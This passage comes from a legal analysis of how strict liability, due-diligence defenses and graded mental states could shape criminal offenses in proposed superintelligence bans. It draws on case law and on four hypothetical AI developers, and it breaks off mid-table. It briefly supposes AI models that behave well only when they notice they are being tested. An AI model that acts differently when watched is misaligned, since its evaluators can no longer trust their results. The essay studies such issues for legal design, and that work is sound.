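English courts use a similar presumption. Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, rented a farmhouse and let rooms to students, who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis. The House of Lords quashed the conviction in *Sweet v Parsley* (1970). Lord Reid said that, when a statute is silent, judges must presume that Parliament did not want to make criminals of people who were not blameworthy.

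*Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1985) shows how a prosecutor can overcome the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind. Part of a building under construction had collapsed, and the authorities charged people involved in the project with departing materially from the approved plans. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Hong Kong, held that the defendants could be guilty without knowing the departure was material, although the maximum sentence was three years in prison. Lord Scarman said that the presumption is especially strong for "truly criminal" offenses, and that courts can set it aside only if the statute clearly requires them to, the subject is one of social concern such as public safety, and strict liability would encourage people to take more care.

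Although a superintelligence ban concerns public safety, a court would probably read a mental state into an offense that doesn't mention one. A crime with a life sentence is clearly "truly criminal", and strict liability would not make D more careful, since D had already taken every precaution. The presumption would also probably lead an English court to hold that "intentionally" in section 9 of the British draft requires more than D's intention to release its model.

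Parliament can still override the presumption, even for an offense that carries a life sentence. In a second *R v G* (2008), a 15-year-old boy had sex with a 12-year-old girl and said she had told him she was 15. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for rape of a child under 13, which carries a maximum of life imprisonment and requires no mental state about the child's age. That was clear from the statute, because other offenses in it mention a reasonable belief about age and this one does not. A court could read a superintelligence act the same way if some sections mentioned knowledge and the main offense did not.

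### Fines without fault

The *Model Penal Code* permits strict liability mainly when the conviction cannot lead to prison. Under section 2.05, if a conviction for an offense defined outside the Code depends on strict liability for any material element, the offense is only a "violation". A violation is not a crime, and the court can impose only a fine, forfeiture or another civil penalty. Prosecutors who want a heavier sentence can charge and prove at least negligence instead.

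This approach would distinguish sensibly between the hypothetical developers. D would pay a fine and might lose its model, and removing the model matters more to the public than punishing D's executive. C could go to prison only if prosecutors proved that its failure to test was negligent. But Congress has never adopted section 2.05, and states that have adopted it can make exceptions in later statutes.

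The White House's *Executive Order 14294* (2025), which President Trump signed on May 9, moved federal policy in a similar direction by declaring strict-liability regulatory crimes "disfavored". Agencies that write rules with criminal penalties should now specify a mental state for each element, and any strict-liability offense they propose must go through an extra review. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), agencies must also publish guidance on when they will refer violations for prosecution, taking into account the harm, the accused's gain and whether the accused knew the conduct was unlawful.

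Several agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, published such guidance in the summer of 2025, mostly following the order's list of factors. Agencies must also publish annual reports listing their criminal regulatory offenses and the mental state for each, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14294*. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) thought the practical effects might be limited.

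The order would have little effect on a superintelligence ban. It governs agencies, so it cannot add a mental state requirement to an offense that Congress has written, and a later president could revoke it. It might influence rules made by the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, but it exempts national security functions, and the department could plausibly describe much of its work as national security.

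### Is it fair to punish the blameless?

Herbert Packer, a Stanford law professor, made the classic case against strict liability in a 1962 article on the Supreme Court. He argued that it is unjust because a conviction stigmatizes someone who is not to blame. He also thought it ineffective, because people who do not know the facts that make their conduct criminal have not shown that they need deterring, reforming or locking up.

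Larkin (2010) adds that strict liability offenses survive partly because the public pays little attention to criminal practice as long as not too many innocent people are convicted, so legislators feel no pressure to change the rules. A superintelligence trial would get attention, but after a disaster the public might not want to hear that the defendant had been careful.

Defenders of strict liability reply that Packer looks at the wrong moment, because D chose to enter a dangerous business even though it could not have prevented the result once the run started. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued in 1960 that strict liability may make people more careful than a negligence rule would, and may keep those who doubt their own competence out of the activity. A ban's sponsors would probably welcome both effects. Prosecutors would also not have to prove what an executive believed, which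 would be the hardest part of a trial under a knowledge requirement.

Brickey (1982) defends a strict standard for corporate officials, arguing that it promotes corporate responsibility and that administrative enforcement practices soften its potential harshness. The second argument is reassuring where inspectors see thousands of similar violations and can save prosecution for the worst. But there might be only one superintelligence case, with enormous public pressure to charge somebody, so officials would have no routine practice to restrain them.

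The Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable* rejects a blanket condemnation of these offenses but supports the courts' presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind, since legislators who leave out a mental state may not have thought about it.

The deterrence argument is good, but it is not enough to justify strict liability for superintelligence offenses. D had already followed all the rules, so it could have taken more care only by not training the model. If legislators want developers to stay away from runs like D's, they can prohibit those runs directly, and prosecutors would not need strict liability to convict a company that went ahead anyway. If legislators want to allow such runs, it is hard to see why D should go to prison.

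## Does strict liability with a due-diligence defense fit better?

Under strict liability with a due-diligence defense, the prosecution proves what the developer did, and the developer has to prove that it took reasonable care. The defense would probably protect Developer D, which took every precaution, but not Developer C, which never tested its belief. A negligence offense would distinguish them too, but the prosecution would have to prove the carelessness. Strict liability with this defense works better for measurable steps toward superintelligence, such as a large training run without a license, than for the finished system. A trial over the finished system would come too late, and nobody can yet describe how to build one carefully.

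### The Canadian middle category

In 1970 the Canadian city of Sault Ste. Marie hired Cherokee Disposal to get rid of its garbage. Cherokee covered some freshwater springs with fill and piled the garbage on top, until the mound sloped to within twenty feet of a creek and polluted it. A court convicted Cherokee, and Ontario charged the city as well. One court acquitted the city, a second convicted it, a third quashed the conviction and a fourth ordered a new trial.

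In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that there should be a new trial, but for a different reason. Justice Brian Dickson wrote that courts had too often seen only two options for regulatory offenses, either requiring the prosecution to prove a guilty mind or allowing the accused no defense, however careful he had been.

Dickson kept the requirement of a guilty mind for true crimes, and a legislature could still create absolute liability if it did so clearly. But he put public-welfare offenses such as pollution into a category between the two, which he called strict liability. The prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the accused did the forbidden act. The accused is then acquitted if he proves on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that he took all reasonable care, or that he reasonably believed in facts that would have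 made the act innocent. American lawyers often use "strict liability" for offenses with no such defense, which Canadians call absolute liability.

The category of an offense can decide the outcome, as in a speeding case that Dickson discussed. The driver, Hickey, had relied on his speedometer, and a police test at the scene showed it was broken. One Ontario court acquitted him because his mistake was reasonable. The Court of Appeal restored the conviction because it considered speeding an absolute-liability offense, for which a reasonable mistake is no defense.

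Dickson found no evidence that absolute liability makes people take more care, and he questioned whether it could affect someone who, like Developer D, already takes every reasonable precaution. The other main argument for absolute liability is that trials are quicker if fault is not discussed, but Dickson pointed out that judges hear evidence of care anyway at sentencing.

He still put the burden of proof on the accused, because a company usually knows much better than a prosecutor what it did to avoid an accident. This reason is even stronger for AI developers, because outsiders can sample a polluted creek, but the records of a training run, the tests and the staff's estimates are all inside the company.

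### Prison and the burden of proof

Canada adopted its constitutional Charter of Rights and Freedoms four years later. British Columbia had made driving with a suspended license an absolute-liability offense with a minimum of seven days in prison, even for a driver who did not know about the suspension. In *Reference Re Section 94(2) of the Motor Vehicle Act (B.C.)* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that under the Charter a legislature cannot combine absolute liability with imprisonment.

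Justice Antonio Lamer allowed for exceptional conditions, such as war or an epidemic. A government might argue that superintelligence also qualifies, but his examples are temporary emergencies, and a ban on superintelligence would presumably be permanent.

The Supreme Court of Canada considered the reversed burden of proof in *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991). A travel company had advertised vacations at "wholesale prices", and prosecutors said it charged customers more than it paid. False advertising carried up to five years in prison. The company could avoid conviction by proving it had been diligent, but only if it had also promptly published a correction. The judges unanimously struck down the correction requirement because it could send a careful advertiser to prison.

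The judges voted five to four to uphold the rule that the company had to prove its diligence. Justice Peter Cory reasoned that people who choose to enter a regulated business accept its conditions, and that prosecutors could hardly ever prove carelessness from outside the company. Lamer, by then chief justice, dissented, objecting that a court might convict a company despite a reasonable doubt about whether it had done anything wrong.

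Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that D took all reasonable care. Under the majority's rule D is guilty, because it has not proved that it probably took such care. Lamer would have accepted a milder rule, in which the law presumes carelessness and the accused only has to raise a reasonable doubt about it. D would then be acquitted.

The Ontario judge Rick Libman has suggested a separate category of "aggravated" strict liability for offenses that can lead to prison. He thinks this would help the doctrine survive if the Supreme Court reconsidered whether defendants facing prison should have to prove their diligence.

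English judges are wary of reversed burdens of proof when the sentence is long. In *R v Lambert* (2001), police had caught a man with two kilograms of cocaine in a bag, and the statute, which carried a maximum of life imprisonment, required him to prove that he had not known what was in it. Most of the Law Lords thought that, under the Human Rights Act, the statute should be read as requiring him only to raise the issue, leaving the prosecution to disprove his claim. American constitutional law is more permissive. *Patterson v. New York* (1977) allows a legislature to make the accused prove a defense, unless the defense simply denies an element of the crime. Congress could therefore copy the Canadian rule, though a 20-year sentence would still face the objections to strict liability described in the last section.

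### Workplaces, food and company officers

British workplace safety law puts a similar burden on employers. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to keep employees safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 40 makes an accused employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

Shaun Riley died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over on a Lancashire farm. Nobody saw the accident, and the prosecution could not say exactly why it happened. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords nevertheless upheld the convictions of his employer, the main contractor and a director. The prosecution only had to prove that the work had exposed Riley to a real risk, not identify the precaution the companies had missed.

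This rule would greatly help prosecutors in a superintelligence case. Even the developer's engineers might be unable to explain why one run produced a superintelligence and the previous one did not. Under *Chargot*, the prosecution would have to prove what the run had produced, and the developer would have to show that it could not reasonably have done more to prevent that result.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive regularly reports convictions in more than 90% of the cases in which a court reaches a verdict, although many of those defendants plead guilty. The figure suggests that few employers avoid conviction by proving that they did enough. It does not show that the law makes workplaces safer, since inspectors can choose to prosecute only the strongest cases.

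The Court of Appeal accepted section 40's reversed burden of proof in 2002, partly because the offense in that case could not lead to prison. Parliament has since made most of these offenses punishable by up to two years' imprisonment, which weakens that reason.

Under section 21 of the Food Safety Act 1990, a seller has a defense if he proves that he "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence". A shop that neither made nor imported the food can generally rely on its supplier when selling another company's brand, unless it had reason to suspect a problem. If it sells the food under its own name, it has to show that somebody made reasonable checks. A superintelligence law could similarly require less of a hospital that licenses a model than of the company that trained it.

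American law developed a different defense for executives. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250. The prosecution had to prove that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. He could have argued that he was "powerless" to prevent it, and the prosecution would then have had to prove otherwise beyond a reasonable doubt.

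The *Park* defense is therefore easier to raise than the Canadian one, but the facts are much less likely to support it. D's executive was careful, but he was not powerless, because he could have canceled the run. Sentences under the *Park* rule have usually been light, though in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

Section 2.07(5) of the *Model Penal Code* contains a narrower defense for companies. A company can avoid liability for some offenses by proving that the senior manager responsible for the matter used due diligence to prevent them. This would help a developer whose engineer secretly started a forbidden run. It would not help D against a strict-liability offense, because the defense does not cover offenses that require no mental state. The drafters wanted to protect companies from disobedient employees,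 but D's employees all followed the company's instructions.

### Canada's lapsed AI act

Canada's government proposed using its middle category of offense for AI in the *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022). The bill would have required companies to assess whether a system was "high-impact" and, if so, to find and reduce the risks of harm or bias, monitor whether those measures worked, and notify a minister of material harm. Breaking these rules would have been an offense unless the company proved that it had "exercised due diligence to prevent the commission of the offence". The maximum penalty would have been a fine of $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, with no possibility of prison.

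The act had a separate crime for making a system available while knowing that its use was likely to cause serious injury or substantial property damage, or while being reckless about whether it was. Such harm also had to occur. An individual could face five years in prison "less a day", just below the threshold at which the Charter guarantees a jury trial. The maximum company fine rose to $25 million or 5% of revenue.

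The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* called the second kind of offense "true crimes" and presented regulatory prosecutions as a tool for more serious breaches, such as refusing to obey a ministerial order. A minister could also impose financial penalties without a criminal trial, once regulations had set up a system for them. The penalties were meant to promote compliance and "not to punish".

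The act was cancelled on January 6, 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ends a session and any unfinished bills (DLA Piper, *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again*, 2025), so no court has had to decide what due diligence means under it. The government's next attempt, Bill C-34 of June 2026, is narrower and would give companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. One safety advocate told the Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness depends heavily on how the details are worked out (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026).

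The lapsed act is a good model for pairing offenses but a poor one for deciding when they should apply. According to the companion document, research was not a regulated activity, and a university researcher who published a new model would have no obligations. The serious crime applied only after somebody had released a system and it had hurt people, so it would not have covered a superintelligence kept inside a laboratory.

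### The defenses in the British draft

Section 13(9) of ControlAI's draft contains a defense of this general kind. It punishes a developer that fails "without reasonable excuse" to take the prescribed precautions. D took all of them, so it needs no excuse. The phrase matters for a company whose data filter failed overnight, or that switched off a safeguard for an hour to stop an intruder.

The draft leaves open who has to prove the excuse, but an English court would probably not put the full burden on the developer. In *Polychronakis v Richards & Jerrom* (1998), a case about disobeying an official notice to stop a nuisance, the High Court held that the accused must produce some evidence of an excuse, which the prosecution must then disprove. If courts applied the same rule to section 13(9), it would be more favorable to the accused than the Canadian rule and close to the one Lamer wanted.

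Section 22(2) is much less generous. It applies only to individuals, who have to "show" that they did not intend to take part in activities that "would or might" amount to an offense or contribute to one, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to make sure they were not. An individual must meet all three conditions, whereas in Canada reasonable care or a reasonable mistake is enough.

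The word "might" makes the British test especially hard to meet. An engineer at any leading AI company could reasonably know that the company's work might contribute to superintelligence, whether or not it ever does. Read literally, the test therefore rules out the defense for most people who build these systems, including careful people at D, though a caterer or an accountant could still use it.

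The conditions also conflict. Suppose an employee at Developer B worries about the 10% estimate, argues for more tests and writes to the board. She has taken reasonable steps, but her letters prove that she knew what might happen, so she fails the second condition. Her best protection would be section 24, which requires a whistleblowing scheme with immunity for people who report in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. If she complained only inside the company, she might have no protection.

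Some offenses in the draft carry a life sentence, so a court might follow *Lambert* and read "show" as requiring only some evidence. That would make each condition easier to satisfy, but she would still have to satisfy all three.

Section 23 deals with accidents differently, through a self-reporting scheme. A developer has to show that it took the prescribed measures, so the scheme works like a due-diligence defense that is available before anyone brings charges. This improves on a courtroom defense because it gives the developer a reason to call the authorities on the day it discovers the accident. The scheme must also reduce the liability of people who help identify or prosecute someone else's offense, if they come forward before they are under investigation.

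But the draft's offenses would take effect three months after royal assent, while the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme. A developer that discovered in the fourth month that it had accidentally built a superintelligence might have to choose between hiding it and confessing without protection.

| Law | What the accused can argue | Who has to prove it | Maximum prison term |
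|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution law in *Sault Ste. Marie* | Reasonable care, or a reasonable mistake about the facts | The accused | 1 year, for a repeat conviction |
| Health and Safety at Work Act, s. 40 | It was not reasonably practicable to do more | The accused | 2 years |
| Food Safety Act, s. 21 | All reasonable precautions and due diligence | The accused | 2 years |
| US food and drug law after *Park* | The executive was powerless to prevent the violation | The prosecution, once the executive raises it | 1 year for a first offense |
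| *Model Penal Code*, s. 2.07(5) | The responsible senior manager used due diligence | The company | None, because the defense is for organizations |
| Canada's lapsed AI act, regulatory offenses | Due diligence | The accused | None |
| UK draft, s. 13(9) | A reasonable excuse | Probably the prosecution, once the accused raises it | None |
| UK draft, s. 22(2) | No intention, no way of knowing, and all reasonable steps | The individual | Life, for the gravest offenses |

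Except in section 22(2) of the British draft, the prison sentences are short or there are none. The sponsors' summary of the American bill mentions no due-diligence defense, and reversing the burden of proof would not fit with the bill's 20-year maximum sentence. Legislators who want the Canadian approach would have to give up long sentences for these offenses.

### The finished system or a step toward it

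The pollution in Sault Ste. Marie happened in 1972, and the Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 1978. That delay is tolerable in pollution law because there are many polluters, each spill is limited, and fining one warns the others. If the sponsors of the two superintelligence bills are right about the danger, there may be no second offense for the first prosecution to prevent.

An offense of producing a superintelligence without reasonable care would therefore have to work almost entirely by deterrence. This would have some effect, because developers would know they would have to prove their care, which would give C a good reason to run tests. But a developer that expects success to make it enormously powerful or rich may not worry much about a fine, and there may be no trial if it fails badly enough.

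Strict liability fits better if the offense is an unlicensed training run above a size limit. Prosecutors could bring a case before anything dangerous existed, and they would have to prove only the run, its size and the lack of a license.

Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations, the threshold reported for the American pause, and a company rents 10,000 chips for 25 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. The company expects the chips to do useful work 40% of the time, for a legal total of about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. Its engineers then improve the software so that the chips do useful work 50% of the time, and the company unintentionally exceeds the limit with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

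If the offense required knowledge, this company would be innocent, and so would one that deliberately kept no count, unless prosecutors could prove willful blindness. Under absolute liability, both would be guilty. With a due-diligence defense, a company that metered the run and had a reasonable plan for stopping it in time could be acquitted if the meter failed, but a company that never counted could not. The defense would also cover a developer that reasonably believed its license was still valid. The Australian case that inspired Dickson, *Proudman v. Dayman* (1941), involved a similar mistake by a person accused of letting an unlicensed driver use a car.

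Most large companies know how big their training runs are, so prosecutors could often prove knowledge anyway. Strict liability would mainly help when a company spread the work among subsidiaries or rented computers and no single employee knew the total, because prosecutors would not have to add together what different people knew.

The defense matters more if the offense is defined by abilities instead of size. A developer can measure how much computing it uses, but it may not know that a model has learned to break into computers until somebody tests the model. Absolute liability would punish every developer whose model turned out to have a forbidden skill. With the defense, a developer would be acquitted if it had tested at sensible intervals and stopped when it found the skill. C would be guilty because it tests nothing.

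A size limit on training runs would not help if superintelligence could be built with little compute, because a run below the limit would need no license and would involve no precursor offense, however careless the developer was. Lawmakers could lower the limit as methods improve, but they might learn about a new method only after somebody had used it.

### What would reasonable care be?

A Canadian court compares the accused with "a reasonable person in similar circumstances", according to Criminal Law Notebook. Engineers can describe what such a person does with a landfill, because people have built thousands of them, but nobody has built a superintelligence and kept it under control. Pinsent Masons reports that a taskforce on AI liability in English private law concluded that the standard of "reasonable skill and care" with AI will change over time even for ordinary professionals, such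 as doctors and auditors.

When he introduced the British bill, Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". If he is right, care in controlling a superintelligence cannot be a defense, because a company has no adequate method to follow. Care could only mean taking steps to avoid creating one, such as training in stages, testing at each stage and stopping well short of the danger. Developer A, which is trying to create one, could never prove it had taken such steps.

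British safety law has a rough method for deciding how much care is enough. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a falling rock. The employer has to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and can leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. B's best precaution would be to cancel the run or train a smaller model. That would cost B a great deal of money, but it is hard to call any company's loss grossly disproportionate to a 10% chance of superintelligence.

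B would object that this rule could prohibit its whole business. Under workplace law, regulators normally take for granted that the mine will open and consider only how to run it safely. But British regulators do treat some risks as too high whatever the benefits. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive in 2001 suggested a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 members of the public exposed to a risk. If, as assumed earlier, a superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, B's run would expose each person to a 1% risk of death, a hundred times that limit. The 10% figure is a guess, but it would have to fall to 0.1% before B's run met the limit.

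The British draft would have the government set part of the standard of diligence in advance. Before prescribing precautions, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a statement explaining which threats they address, how each should reduce the risk, and what evidence shows that together they provide "a reasonable degree of assurance". The Home Secretary would have to review it at least every six months. Developers would then have a published standard to follow, and courts would not have to invent one after the event.

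However, a company can follow the rules without taking reasonable care. Suppose D's engineers had seen earlier models behave well only when they seemed to notice they were being tested. D would then know the prescribed tests were unreliable, and a careful company would have told the regulator or added tests of its own. If D knew of no such problem, its compliance should be very strong evidence of care.

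Judges would have to assess D's precautions after learning that they had failed. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, examines the role of hindsight in recent Canadian decisions and contrasts it with the position of businesses, which must prepare for "as yet unknown events". Lower courts also find the defense difficult to apply, and *Due Diligence in Environmental Offences* describes the case law as "replete with" decisions overturned on appeal because the trial court had misapplied it. Those cases involved known pollutants, and a trial about a new kind of machine would presumably be harder. To counter hindsight, the regulator could record its view of D's precautions before the run, which would give the court a judgment made without knowledge of the outcome.

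### Should D go free?

If D proves all this, punishing it would achieve very little, for the reasons Dickson gave, and would discourage it from reporting. But an acquittal would leave D with the model. Section 17 of the British draft requires the court to confiscate the model when it convicts a developer of a main offense, and that power does not apply if D is acquitted.

The Home Secretary could still give D an emergency direction. It can require any steps that the Home Secretary considers "necessary and proportionate", which might include deleting the model, but it lasts no more than six months at a time. An explicit power to seize or destroy any superintelligence, no matter who made it or how carefully, would be simpler. Sanders and Casar apparently want their new agency to have this power. Legislators could then let D be acquitted without leaving it in possession of the superintelligence.

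### Could a large company buy its acquittal with paperwork?

A large company can afford manuals, committees and compliance officers, and it will present them in court as evidence of due diligence. An English case suggests that this can work. The supermarket chain Tesco advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but one of its shops ran out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords acquitted the company because its directors had set up a proper system of supervision and the manager's mistake did not count as the company's.

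That reasoning would be alarming if applied to AI. A developer would be innocent if its board had approved an excellent safety policy, even if a team leader skipped the tests to meet a deadline.

Courts have been stricter in other cases. In *Garrett v Boots Chemists* (1980), a pharmacy chain that had sold pencils containing too much lead argued that it had told its suppliers to obey the rules. The High Court rejected this defense because Boots could have tested a few pencils itself, though it remarked that a village shop might not have to do as much. In *R v Gateway Foodmarkets* (1997), a workplace safety case, the Court of Appeal held a supermarket company responsible for its local managers' failures even though head office had taken care. Legislators could apply the *Gateway* rule to AI by treating a company as diligent only if the people running the project were diligent too.

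Dickson's own test for companies was similar. The company has to show that it had a proper system and took reasonable steps to make it work. A 1992 Canadian trial shows how this can work with directors. Bata Industries had let chemicals leak from old drums at a shoe factory it owned. The judge convicted two directors who were responsible for the site and knew about the problem, but acquitted the chairman, who rarely visited and had acted on the environmental problems people brought to him. This is fair enough for a chairman of many factories, but the same approach at an AI company could reward a chief executive for keeping away from the safety team.

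The British draft deals with the problem of companies relying on paperwork better than any of these cases. Under section 25, inspectors could demand access to a model and test it themselves. They could also prevent the developer from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, so that it could not train the model to pass them. A company with perfect files would have trouble showing due diligence if its model had an obvious hacking ability.

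Small developers might still be at a disadvantage, since they can't afford as many precautions. The Canadian government said it would not expect smaller firms to have the same governance structures and procedures as large ones. That was sensible for an act that dealt mainly with things like biased hiring software, but it would make less sense for training runs that could produce a superintelligence, because a run is no safer when thirty people do it instead of three thousand. A small company could be excused from forming a safety committee, but if it can't afford the tests, it should not get a license for the run.

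## Can one ban use several mental states at once?

Yes, American laws on water pollution, exports and chemical weapons already do this. They impose civil penalties on companies that break a rule without meaning to and reserve long prison terms for people who break it knowingly. A superintelligence ban could fine a company that passed a size limit by mistake, imprison executives who, like Developer B's, ran a 10% risk, and keep the longest sentences for Developer A, which wants superintelligence. Prosecutors would still choose which offense to charge, and most objections to such a law concern that choice.

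### One act, several penalties

One ban can use several mental states by setting a different punishment for each, which lawyers call grading. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who kills purposely or knowingly commits murder and can get life in prison. A reckless killing is normally manslaughter, with a maximum of ten years, and a negligent killing carries up to five. The victim dies in every case, so the difference in punishment comes from the killer's state of mind.

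The American superintelligence bill seems to grade its penalties much less. According to Reason, its criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations, and the summary by Sanders and Casar gives a single maximum of 20 years. A company that recklessly exceeded the size limit during the pause might therefore face the same maximum as one that set out to build a superintelligence.

### The Clean Water Act

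The Clean Water Act forbids discharging pollutants into American waters without a permit or in breach of one. The Environmental Protection Agency lists negligent and knowing discharge as crimes with the same physical elements but different mental states.

| Violation | What the government must prove about the mind | Maximum prison term, first conviction | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil violation | Nothing | None | About $68,000 a day (2025) |
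| Negligent violation | A lack of reasonable care | 1 year | $25,000 a day |
| Knowing violation | Knowledge of the facts that make the discharge illegal | 3 years | $50,000 a day |
| Knowing endangerment | A knowing violation, and knowledge that it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 15 years | $250,000, or $1 million for an organization |

The maximum criminal penalties double for a second conviction. Inflation adjustments have raised the civil fine above the daily fines for negligent and knowing violations, but another statute lets courts fine a convicted defendant up to twice the loss the crime caused. For smaller matters, the agency can impose penalties itself after giving notice and a chance for a hearing, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the act.

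In 1994 Attique Ahmad, who owned a gas station in Conroe, Texas, pumped out an underground tank that water had leaked into. Several thousand gallons of gasoline went into the sewers and a creek, and officials evacuated two schools. Ahmad said he thought he was pumping water. In *United States v. Ahmad* (1996), a federal appeals court reversed his convictions for knowing violations because the jury instructions had not required proof that he knew it was gasoline. On a negligence charge, jurors could have convicted him if they found that a careful owner would have noticed the gasoline. Developer C is in a similar position because it believes, without testing, that its model is an ordinary one.

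Knowing endangerment is even harder to prove. In 1988, schoolchildren on a field trip to Staten Island found vials of human blood, some infected with hepatitis B, on the shore. Geronimo Villegas, who co-owned a blood-testing laboratory, had left vials at the edge of the Hudson River. A jury convicted him of knowing endangerment, but the trial judge threw out those counts because the evidence did not show he knew that injury was highly probable. A superintelligence law with the same wording would be nearly useless against B, which thinks disaster is improbable and would deny that any danger was imminent.

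American prosecutors use criminal environmental law sparingly. Across all its statutes, the EPA concluded about 1,850 civil cases in fiscal year 2024 and reported charges against 121 criminal defendants. A 2014 study by David Uhlmann, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, found that 96% of prosecutions from 2005 to 2010 involved serious harm, deception, repeated violations, or operating outside the permit system altogether. This suggests that prosecutors mostly leave ordinary carelessness to civil enforcement, even though the act lets them charge negligence as a crime.

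### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the United States uses to restrict sales of advanced AI chips, has a simpler structure. The Commerce Department can fine an exporter without proving any fault, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that reading of an earlier version of the rules in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). The maximum fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove that the exporter acted "willfully".

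Federal courts usually take "willfully" to mean that the accused knew his conduct was illegal. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a man had bought pistols through other people in Ohio, filed off the serial numbers and sold them on Brooklyn street corners without a dealer's license. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was breaking the law, and his efforts to hide the sales were good evidence that he did. They did not have to prove that he knew about the licensing requirement.

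Two cases against technology companies show the difference. Seagate sold Huawei more than seven million hard drives after the government restricted such sales. The company maintained that the rule did not cover its drives, and in 2023 it agreed to a civil penalty of $300 million. The Commerce Department did not have to prove that Seagate knew it was wrong. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, supplied a Chinese military university, and employees of its Chinese subsidiary disguised the customer's name. In 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to a criminal conspiracy and pay about $140 million in all, less than half of Seagate's penalty, partly because its illegal sales were far smaller.

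This division would suit a limit on the size of training runs. A developer that miscounted the computing power it used would pay a civil fine, while one that hid a run's size by splitting it among subsidiaries could face prison.

### Chemical weapons

The American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model for a superintelligence ban, because it prohibits a weapon outright while regulating ordinary companies that handle the same ingredients. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 metric tons of it a year has to declare its production, and a site that makes more than 200 can expect routine inspections. Failing to keep required records can bring a civil fine, and knowingly violating the inspection and record-keeping rules can bring up to a year in prison. Anyone who knowingly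 develops, possesses or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for any number of years, or for life if somebody dies.

Officials can therefore require a plastics company to report its phosgene without suspecting it of making weapons. B could likewise have to report its large training runs without anyone accusing it of pursuing superintelligence.

The government can also sue for a lesser remedy for the weapons offense itself, a civil penalty of up to $100,000. It then has to show only that the violation probably happened, instead of proving it beyond a reasonable doubt.

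The most serious offense needs the most careful wording. After Carol Anne Bond discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend, she spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least two dozen times, and the friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed her conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014), holding that Congress had not clearly meant the chemical weapons law to cover a local assault. If a superintelligence law defined its most serious offense as loosely, a prosecutor might use it against a company that had improved an AI shopkeeper.

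### Building a superintelligence ban this way

Suppose Congress created three offenses. The least serious would cover training a model with more than 10^25 operations without a charter. Stan reports that the American bill contains this limit and permit requirement. Prosecutors would not have to prove a mental state, but due diligence would be a defense, and the penalty would be a fine and the loss of the model. The middle offense would cover recklessly creating a substantial risk of superintelligence, whether or not one resulted, and would carry a few years in prison. The most serious, with a maximum of 20 years, would cover purposely developing a superintelligence, or knowingly keeping or deploying one.

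If B started a run without a charter on 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time, the run would pass 10^25 operations before the end of the third day. Prosecutors could prove this from the data center's records. B might already be guilty of reckless endangerment, because its executive read the 10% estimate before ordering the run. Neither charge requires the run to succeed, so officials could stop it in the first week and still prosecute a completed crime.

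If the run produces a superintelligence, B is not guilty of the most serious offense at that moment. B becomes guilty if it learns what the model is, has a reasonable time to hand it over, and instead keeps or releases it.

If B instead showed officials the 10% estimate and got a charter, the charter should be a complete defense to the endangerment charge, provided B had disclosed everything it knew. This would give B a reason to write down its estimates and disclose them.

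Jurors often confuse knowledge with recklessness, so the three offenses also differ in what the accused did. A jury can decide whether a company held a charter, or kept a model after reading the test results, without distinguishing one mental state from another.

### Who is guilty, and when

The next table applies each mental state separately to the four developers, under the American definition of superintelligence. It assumes that every run ends in a superintelligence, that the law covers attempts, and that only Developer D has a charter. The knowledge row also covers keeping or releasing the finished system.

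| Offense | A, which wants superintelligence | B, which saw a 10% risk | C, which never tested its belief | D, which took every precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Guilty of attempt once the run starts, and of the full offense when the system exists | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knowledge | As for purpose | Guilty if it learns what the finished model is and keeps or releases it | As for B, or if it deliberately avoids finding out | As for B |
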